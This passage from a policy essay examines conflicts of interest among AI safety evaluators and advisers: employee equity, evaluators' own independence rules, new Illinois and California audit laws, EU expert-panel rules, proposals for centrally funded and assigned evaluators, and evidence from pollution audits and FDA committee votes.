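Barnes had OpenAI shares from working there. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any she received. She later sold all of them to reduce real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. She said she would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell. It also didn't let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. Her experience supports the claim that former employees sometimes can't divest when they want to. A simple remedy would be for developers to let anyone who leaves for an evaluator sell or donate their shares at once.

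Selling ended Barnes's financial interest, but she had also signed an agreement with OpenAI that barred her from disparaging the company. She assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and OpenAI later told her by email that it would release her from the non-disparagement clause. In her experience, confidentiality agreements, companies' informal power and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts did more to discourage criticism than such clauses did. For instance, a company could be less willing to work with a critic or could make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

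A similar argument broke out online after a researcher joined Anthropic to work on the character of its model, Claude, and planned to accept equity. A critic said that, as a basic precaution, someone in such a job should not stand to lose a fortune by finding the model unsafe. An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that they barely affected his decisions, and that his colleagues and surroundings probably biased him much more. Another participant said his impression was weak evidence, because people do not notice everything that influences them.

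The researcher accepted that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He kept them for the time being, partly to donate and partly for his own and his family's security, and said he might give them up later. He also raised a problem with a general ban. Equity is a large part of pay at these companies, so safety staff without it would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some good people would choose that work instead. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the equivalent in cash.

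Giving the shares away does not fully resolve the conflict of interest. According to the discussion, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity. Suppose an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half and receives the match in shares. Charities then stand to gain $20 million. If she reports a danger and the share price falls by 10%, she loses $500,000 herself and the charities lose $2 million. Without the pledge, she would lose $1 million and the charities would lose nothing. An altruistic employee could find the first outcome harder to accept.

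Equity may even help someone inside a company, because she can tell her colleagues that a costly delay will hurt her too. That doesn't work for an outside adviser, because her audience usually can't tell which recommendations would help the company. Outsiders therefore have much less to gain from owning shares, and Barnes was right to sell.

### Accusations as a tactic

Supporters of managed ties also worry that opponents use charges of conflict to avoid answering arguments. Almost everyone with relevant experience has some connection to a developer, a donor or a campaign, so a determined critic can nearly always find one. Such charges are easy to make but can be expensive to answer. Hendrycks gave up his whole stake in Gray Swan to answer one.

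The people who disclose most are also the easiest to accuse. Critics of Britain's AI taskforce drew on relationships that Open Philanthropy had disclosed. If each disclosure leads to calls for exclusion, people with ties will learn to disclose as little as the rules allow. A clear policy can protect those who disclose by letting them show that they declared an interest and followed the agreed remedy.

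However, a critic's motives do not make a charge false, and Hendrycks did own a stake in a company that might have profited from SB 1047. Outsiders cannot know the motives of critics or advisers, but they can check whether an adviser's tie exists, ask what it could have influenced, and apply the same test to the critics. In the fight over SB 1047, that test would also have covered the investors who opposed the bill.

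### Who writes and enforces the rules

The organizations bound by these rules wrote most of them. METR and Apollo each wrote their own policy, and METR and SecureBio both contributed to AEF-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* has three co-authors from METR and two from Apollo, although it states that authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Its main proposal would also create a lot of work for evaluators, as SB 1047 might have done for Gray Swan.

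Self-interest does not explain everything in these documents. The paper argues against letting audited companies pay their auditors directly, even though Apollo earns money that way. METR gave up a source of donations when it tightened its rule. People who do the work also know which loopholes matter, and because the field is so new, a government that wanted rules would probably have to consult them anyway.

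Enforcement is the more serious weakness. Apollo recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest", but Apollo decides who fits that description. METR reduces conflicts "where possible" and judges for itself what is possible. An outsider could catch METR accepting a publicly announced grant from a developer, but couldn't easily discover that an Apollo employee had kept some shares and stayed on an evaluation. Evaluators could make such breaches easier to detect by stating in each report who had declared an interest and who had been recused.

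Companies have even more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how the industry group's members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. A developer that finds one evaluator's terms too strict can look for another. Apollo promises to resist a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, and Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. But standard contracts work only if companies can't hire auditors who refuse to use them.

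A voluntary rule is also easy to reverse. METR used to accept some donations from developers' employees and now accepts none, but it could change the rule back without outside approval if money ran short.

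## The case for rules set and enforced from outside the companies

Evaluators' own policies are voluntary and easy to change, so some researchers and legislators conclude that independence should not rest on an evaluator's character or on a contract with the company under review. They want an outside body to decide who is qualified to assess a developer, who pays for the work and who gets each assignment. The system would then depend much less on evaluators being unusually honest, because it should also work with ordinary people who would rather not lose a client.

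Rules that settle only who is qualified to audit may achieve little if companies still choose and pay their auditors. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies designated by the US government to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and both states leave developers to choose and pay their auditors.

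### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. Every large frontier developer will have to hire an independent third party once a year to check whether it complies with the Act. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use third parties, not to have an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

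Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can still charge for the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. If the ban covers shares owned by individual staff, it is stricter than the compromise Brundage and colleagues proposed, which would let most of an audit team keep their shares. If it covers only the firm's own holdings, it does not address conflicts from staff shareholdings, which are more common.

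The clause would disqualify METR if the state treated the free tokens that METR accepts from developers as a financial interest, even though it would allow a firm whose income came entirely from developers' audit fees.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form, according to Wilson Sonsini. The public gets far less, a "high-level summary" of the audit that the developer must post within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must also keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026), so an investigator could later compare it with the summary.

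The fine for breaking the law is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Anthropic takes in $3 million roughly every 24 minutes, based on the revenue Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would therefore probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

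In a committee hearing on 13 May, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the state's AI bill would stop his next-door neighbour from auditing a developer, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then amended the bill to require that an auditor have "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But Kalkar and colleagues, in their survey of the legislation, found no body in Illinois that designates auditors. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

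### California's designated evaluators and registered auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", groups with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law doesn't require developers to hire a designated organisation or evaluators to become one.

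The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The applicant must have no "operational or management dependence" on them. That phrase omits financial dependence, and the law expressly allows payment at market rates if it does not depend on results. An organisation that earned all its income from one developer could therefore qualify, unless the agency used its discretion to write a stricter rule.

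Designated organisations will report each year on changes in their governance and on funding changes that bear on their independence. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing them, and the grounds it must consider include conflicts that impair independence.

A developer might volunteer for an assessment because it could help in a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Connecticut offers something similar to companies in its own pilot scheme. This gives developers a reason to be audited, but also a reason to look for an auditor whose report will help them in court.

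The other bill, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the state from 1 January 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the definition, so evaluators such as METR and Apollo could probably do much of their current work without registering.

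AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the three laws. An auditor must refuse an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship, apart from reasonable pay for the audit, that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The auditor also can't evaluate a system or process that it materially designed for the client. This might prevent METR from auditing a developer's safety policy if METR had drafted enough of it. Nobody can work on an audit if the client employed them within the past 12 months in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

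Earlier drafts were stricter. One banned every financial interest in the client except the fee. That ban would have been easier to check than the final law's test of what might impair independence. The drafts also barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone could finish a favourable report and apply to the developer a few days later. Koivula and Tlaie had warned about this kind of move.

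Registered auditors must give the state their contact details, certifications and an account of the standards they use, but the statute's list does not include their owners, funders or clients. People who suspect a conflict can report it to the agency, which may investigate and can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

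| Law | Applies to | Disqualifying ties | Required reports | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, which must hire an auditor every year | Financial interests in either direction, except the audit fee; pay that depends on results | Public summary of each audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
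| California SB 813 | Evaluators that want state designation | Operational or management dependence on the client; pay that depends on results | Yearly account of methods and of relevant changes in funding | Suspension or loss of designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls for compliance with state law | Relationships likely to impair independence; review of one's own work; a relevant job with the client in the past 12 months | Business details, certifications and audit standards | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |

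### The EU's scientific panel and code of practice

The European Union has rules for individuals who advise its AI regulator. Article 68 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel's tasks include alerting the office to systemic risks. Its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, cannot take instructions from anyone in their panel work, and must publicly declare their interests.

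That last rule would have made Britain's AI taskforce in 2023 much easier to judge, because outsiders could have read what Christiano and Clifford had declared. The article's weakness is that it doesn't define "independent". A person with a current post at xAI would presumably not qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers a professor whose laboratory receives Google grants, or someone who left OpenAI three years ago and still has friends there. The Commission has to decide such cases when it selects members.

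The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluators, not advisers. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer conducts the search and has some reason not to search hard.

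### Advisers outside the rules

All of these rules would have allowed Hendrycks's positions at xAI and Scale AI, and none of the American ones would have required him to report them. The laws in Illinois and California apply to audits, and he was not conducting one. For the same reason, they do not cover Sunak's work for Microsoft and Anthropic, the members of OpenAI's council on well-being, or Anthropic's trustees. Article 68 would apply to such people only if they wanted to join the EU's panel.

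Legislators have some reason for stopping there. An audit is a defined product that other people rely on, whereas advice can be anything from a formal report to a conversation over dinner. Requiring every adviser to register would be hard to enforce and might discourage companies from asking for advice. A narrower rule could apply only when an adviser speaks to the public's representatives. In the invented case of Alder, the committee could have required all witnesses to declare their ties before testifying.

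### Central payment and assignment

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which companies pay for evaluations but do not choose the evaluator. A designation body would decide which organisations were qualified and check their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect mandatory fees from developers, and later from other companies that use AI. It would then assign and pay evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

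When an evaluation was due, qualified organisations would submit plans to an allocation committee. The committee would first assess their expertise, security and conflicts of interest, then compare costs only among those that were good enough. If several were, it would choose by competition or rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not name a replacement. The fund would pay when the evaluator completed agreed stages of work, whatever it found. Evaluators would not earn more for finding more faults, since that would bias them towards reporting faults.

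Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators would then know that someone else might check their work.

The model for the fees is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The law requires those companies to fund the board, and the SEC oversees its budget. Drug companies pay similar fees for government review of their products. By contrast, Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board needs more from Meta to continue, so Kalkar and colleagues consider the arrangement reliant on the company's goodwill.

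Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler pool in 2025. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of what it spent on equipment and facilities for general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, close to the average audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, would provide the first money. Setting up this pool would be quicker than waiting for legislation, but a developer unhappy with the first few reports could stop paying.

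Rotation limits how close an assessor can become to a client, but it also discards knowledge of that client. A team in its third year with a developer knows where the records are and which explanations have changed since the last assessment. If a new team needs six months to learn this and every assignment lasts two years, the fund loses a quarter of each assignment to learning. Longer assignments would reduce that loss but give loyalty more time to develop. A compromise would be to keep some records and specialists while replacing the person who signs the conclusions.

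### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had a system much like this one. Heavily polluting factories had to commission yearly audits of their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed these arrangements for a random subset of 473 factories.

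In the reformed group, the regulator's scheme assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians revisited some of these factories and repeated the measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones they would check. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings. Factories outside this group continued to hire their own auditors.

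Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of smoke pollution, when repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. In the reformed group, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Factories in that group also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

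These results are the best evidence for having someone other than the company assign and pay auditors. They also suggest that auditors had reported dishonestly mainly because of the old system, since some worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one.

However, because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and the risk of a repeat measurement each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only the central fund might see much less improvement. Illinois and California have copied neither the fund nor the random assignment.

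Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and compare readings. Evaluators can rerun a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and a central fund could pay for that. But nobody can measure this way whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and two honest experts may disagree. The experiment therefore supports outside assignment most strongly for repeatable tests. For broader judgements, it shows only that auditors respond to who hires them, which is still a good reason not to let the developer hire them.

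### Publication and continued access

An evaluator that owes nothing to a developer may still be unable to tell the public what it found. In California, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client but doesn't give the auditor a right to publish it. The bill protects an auditor's employees if they tell the authorities that the auditor has broken the law, but not if they tell the public about a dangerous model. In Illinois, the developer publishes the audit summary.

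Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the developer and the designation body. A report that called for corrective action would also go to a regulator or court. The public would receive a statement of what the evaluator assessed, the overall result and its limits. The developer could dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators, but unresolved problems would stay on the record. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents.

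This is a reasonable compromise on trade secrets, though it gives the public only an outline. A stronger law would let evaluators publish any safety finding after removing details that could help an attacker or a competitor. A neutral body would have to settle disputes over what to remove, because developers would otherwise be tempted to call embarrassing details trade secrets.

A right to publish would be of little use if the developer could then withdraw the evaluator's resources. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests, but did not control the computers, funding and model access they depended on, never had more than partial independence. They count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw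 them, whereas a philanthropic grant is secure for its term.

By that measure, METR's income is more independent than its access. A law could protect access by requiring developers to give it to whichever evaluator the fund assigned, for as long as the assignment lasted. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliate to face penalties.

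### Slow rules and few assessors

New models arrive much faster than new laws take effect. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. At that rate, a developer would release about 14 models between the signing of AB 1405 and the day its registration duty begins. The delay matters less for Illinois's audits, which check a company's compliance and controls and don't need to examine each model separately. The delay could do more damage if a law named particular tests, because they might be obsolete before anybody used them. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting the independence rules in the statute and letting a technical body update the tests.

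Some of the delay is also deliberate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will require.

Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers and the evaluators those developers already hire. Many in both groups also have the same friends and similar ideas about risk. Central assignment cannot do much about that, since even a random choice from people who think alike will pick someone with the same views.

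Strict rules make the shortage worse at first. Suppose ten organisations could audit a frontier developer, but three had helped to write its safety policy, two had financial interests in it and one had just completed the maximum term. Only four would remain, and some of those would be busy. A fund could pay to train new evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, but it would have to start years before they were needed.

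Registration could also drive out small groups. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed an earlier draft of the bill, estimated that the scheme would cost the state between $5 million and $10 million a year. If fees covered the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would owe an average of $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a small non-profit, which might be the more independent of the two.

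The California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 1405 was premature because auditors lacked objective standards. Its representative warned that a register would encourage questionable audits, according to Citizen Portal. The lack of standards is a good reason to make modest claims about what an audit proves, but a weaker reason to oppose independence rules, since an auditor can sell her shares in a client before anyone agrees on how to test a model.

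### Capture of the outside body

An outside body can also come to serve the companies it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. The agency that implements SB 813 must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving arguments, but all of them would benefit from easy criteria. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). It also published a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, a figure that warrants the same caution as any sponsor's research.

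OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald. Their support doesn't show that they weakened it, since they may have wanted the public to trust their products, or expected the cost to fall harder on rivals, as in the case of Alder. A clearer warning sign is a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to legislators, as Kalkar and colleagues report. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, even a completely independent evaluator could have very few findings that led to government action.

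Evaluators have interests too. Four members of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation wrote the proposal for a central fund, and mandatory fees would pay for work in their field. Their design limits self-dealing by barring evaluators from running the fund or approving themselves, and it also bars them from selling advice to the companies they assess. But the designation body would have few people to consult besides evaluators and developers, and it could easily come to share their assumptions.

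Dividing the work among several bodies makes capture harder, because a developer would have to win over more of them. It also makes the system slower and more expensive, and many of the necessary institutions do not yet exist. The risk of capture is a poor argument for keeping the current system, because a company that hires its own evaluator already has the influence that capture would give it.

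### Washington's preference for voluntary measures

The federal government preferred a voluntary accord with developers in 2026, but members of Congress proposed binding rules. Under a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations to audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have the Department of Commerce license such organisations and would require an assessment of the largest developers every six months.

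DLA Piper reports that under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would still hire the organisations that audit them. The draft would also protect these auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because a small auditor could not survive a lawsuit over one honest mistake. But an auditor that was merely careless would face no claim for damages, and the developer could keep hiring it.

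Federal legislation had stalled by September, according to MLex (2026), although California's governor and major AI companies were calling for national standards. Companies reasonably object to having to satisfy different rules in each state. A national law could solve that problem and, if it also assigned auditors centrally, would make it much harder for developers to shop for one. The Great American AI Act would instead override some state AI laws and let developers choose their own auditors. If Congress passed something similar before 2028 and it overrode the Illinois law, the first compulsory state audits might never take place.

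## Do unpaid, small or multiple ties bias advice?

Any rule on independence has to define which ties matter. Someone will have to decide, for example, whether California's limits on auditors' relationships cover an unpaid advisory post, a small grant or contracts with three competing developers. The answer depends partly on how such ties affect judgement.

There is very little evidence on whether unpaid, small or multiple ties bias the advice of AI safety advisers. They give much of their advice in private and rarely cast recorded votes that researchers could compare with their ties. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where outside experts have voted on new drugs for decades and have had to report their financial interests.

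### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on drugs. It usually follows their votes but does not have to. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter estimated how different ties changed the odds that a member would vote for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review. The odds are the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one.

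The table gives her results. The last column converts them into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties has an even chance of favouring the sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of a favourable vote, compared with no ties | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | 54% |

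AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that she later gave a conference audience similar figures. A tie to the sponsor raised the chance of a favourable vote by about 10 percentage points overall, while an advisory post or ownership stake raised it from 50% to 85%.

The advisory board result is the most relevant here because Hendrycks's post at xAI and the seats on OpenAI's well-being council are similar roles. The published p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result, implies a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 15 for the odds. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 4.97.

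The posts may not have caused the favourable votes either. A company is likely to invite people who already think well of its research, and some of them would have voted the same way without the invitation. It is reasonable to discount an adviser's vote whether the post influenced her or the company chose her because she already agreed with it. But if selection explains most of the difference, making her resign from the post before she votes would achieve little, because her opinions would stay the same.

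Other researchers have found weaker effects. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the campaign group Public Citizen studied 221 FDA advisory committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. According to Pink Sheet, they found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts and votes, and calculated that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed any outcomes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that a later paper also argued that members' conflicts had little practical effect on committee decisions.

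These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that about 13% of members had a conflict in a typical meeting. On a committee of twelve, that is one or two people. If each was 10 percentage points more likely to support the sponsor, their ties would shift the total by about 0.16 of a vote on average, which would rarely change the result. A legislator who relies on one well-known AI expert has no other advisers to offset any bias that expert has.

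Members of the public can also speak at the committees' meetings, and the evidence on them is more consistent than the evidence on committee members' votes. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results for votes. But speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in favour of the product, with odds 3.0 to 6.1 times as high as for other speakers. Speakers choose whether to attend, so selection probably explains part of this gap too. An AI adviser who testifies on a bill is in a similar position to these speakers.

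The drug evidence applies best to advisers who tell a government or the public about a company. We can infer little from it about the advice they give the company in private. A developer may want candid advice in that setting, and OpenAI's council certainly gave it. AI developers also choose their own advisers, whereas the FDA, not the drug company, chooses the members of its committees.

Drug committees also have clinical trials to discuss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI. A similar tie could therefore well affect AI safety advisers more than it affected the drug committees.

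### Advisers with ties to competitors

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties, although Pham-Kanter had expected members with more ties to be more biased. Members who had received honoraria (fees for talks and similar work) from both the sponsor and competitors were less likely than untied members to favour the sponsor.

Pham-Kanter offered two explanations to Relias Media. People with several clients may depend less on any one of them, or they may already be different, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. An adviser who favours one developer would become less biased by signing a contract with another only if the first explanation is right. Pham-Kanter warned that doctors might seek extra ties to look like the unbiased experts who have many.

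The result is also uncertain, since the same rough calculation gives a plausible range of 0.77 to 1.75 for the odds among members with ties to both sides. That range includes both no effect and 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the sponsor. The study therefore doesn't show that ties to competitors are harmless, or even clearly less harmful than a single tie.

This evidence modestly supports the idea that Sunak's work for both Microsoft and Anthropic would make him less partial to either. It similarly supports the impartiality of evaluators such as METR when they compare different developers' models. It gives no such support on questions where all the developers want the same answer.

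### A rule for the whole industry

If an advisory committee rejects one company's drug, that company's competitors keep their customers, so an adviser who works for both the company and its competitors has interests that partly cancel out. But a rule that binds every company can give all of an adviser's clients the same interest.

Suppose an adviser has equal ties to three AI developers. If a regulator delays one developer's model, and that developer loses $30 million in sales while the other two gain $15 million each, her clients as a group lose nothing. But a bill that made each developer spend $30 million on testing would cost her clients $90 million in total. Her ties would then reinforce one another, because opposing the bill would please all three.

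Medical panels that define diseases are a comparable case, since a broader definition can create customers for every company that sells a treatment. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* reports that Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, each had financial ties to eight of the eleven members of the panel that created the category of "pre-hypertension". On a panel for chronic lung disease, three companies with drugs for the condition each had ties to eleven of the twelve members. This doesn't prove that the ties affected the definitions, since companies also seek out leading specialists. But the members' ties to competing companies were no safeguard, because those companies could all gain from a broader definition.

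*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) counted an author's tie to any major platform as relevant, even if the author's study didn't mention that platform, because findings about social media in general could affect all the companies. By the same reasoning, an adviser to one AI developer has a relevant tie when she discusses a law that covers the whole industry, even if she never mentions that developer.

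The direction of the bias is not always obvious. Developers may disagree about a bill, as they did over SB 1047, and outside evaluators can gain from rules that cost their clients money. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends auditing protocols and stronger standards for AI companies. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells testing and audits to frontier developers and governments, and two of them own part of it. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, so these three have a financial incentive to support regulation even though their company's clients include developers.

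Few studies compare people's ties with their views on general rules. One of the closest is *A new survey to evaluate conflict of interest policies*, which asked staff at academic medical centres about their own institutions' rules. When asked whether the rules on company-provided meals unnecessarily hindered contact with companies, respondents with financial ties to industry gave an average rating of 45%, compared with 35% among those without ties. They were also less convinced that the rules protected patients, giving an average rating of 46%, compared with 58%. Most people in both groups found the policies satisfactory. The ties may have shaped these opinions, or people who disliked the rules may have been more willing to form ties. The rules also restricted the respondents personally, whereas a law on AI testing would not restrict most advisers.

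Research on AI policy has looked more at organisations than at individuals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to American federal agencies. The study found little sign in the comments that businesses overwhelm regulators with technical material, as some scholars fear. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. However, the study sorted commenters by type of organisation, so a professor whose laboratory relied on a developer's grant would have counted as a university commenter. It therefore cannot show whether such grants influence what professors tell regulators.

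*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls it "a red flag" that some of the researchers who want more evidence before governments pass strict AI laws have ties to industry. It argues that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. This history is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it does not show whether researchers with ties ask for it more often than their colleagues. People without ties can also want better evidence, and Hendrycks campaigned for a strict law while he advised xAI.

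### Small favours and unpaid posts

The auditors in Gujarat who reported so many readings just below the legal limit probably did so knowingly. Small favours may bias people without their intending it. L. Lewis Wall, a professor of obstetrics, told Relias Media that even small gifts influence what doctors prescribe. He thought a gift predisposes people to favour the giver, though he did not think a company could buy a doctor with a packet of sweets. He also argued that drug companies would not spend so much on gifts if the gifts did not work.

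The spending is only indirect evidence, since companies can waste money, and they may give most to doctors who already prescribe their drugs. Prescribing also differs from safety advice. A doctor makes many similar choices, so a slight preference can change a few of them without her noticing. An AI adviser may write one long report that other experts read closely, and they might notice the effects of a slight preference. It could more easily affect small decisions made while preparing the report, such as which risks to test for first or whether to describe a result as "concerning".

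People are bad at noticing such effects in themselves. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes researchers who listed a technology company's funding in a paper and then declared that they had no competing interests. They were evidently not hiding the money, and the paper suggests that they may have considered it irrelevant to their choices.

Unpaid ties are even harder to assess. Pham-Kanter's data cover financial interests, so they cannot show how someone like Hendrycks, with a token salary of a dollar a year, would have voted. Her result for advisory board members could reflect the money, the closeness of the relationship or the company's choice of people. She noted that the ties most strongly associated with bias were those with the greatest potential for financial gain, which suggests that money mattered. A token salary removes that influence, but a close relationship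 with the company and the company's choice of adviser could still bias the advice.

Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the often indirect ties between drug companies and the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees. Many of these representatives also help run advocacy groups, and the researchers counted these roles even when they appeared to be unpaid. At 38% of the 234 meetings they examined, held between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

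The representatives are in a similar position to Bengio, whose institute had received grants from Google. The FDA treats such a tie as an appearance issue, which does not require recusal under federal ethics law. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were but did not examine how the representatives voted, so their study cannot show whether the FDA is right to treat such ties more leniently than payments to the members themselves.

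### Company ties among AI academics

Strict limits on small ties would exclude many academics. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had received such funding.

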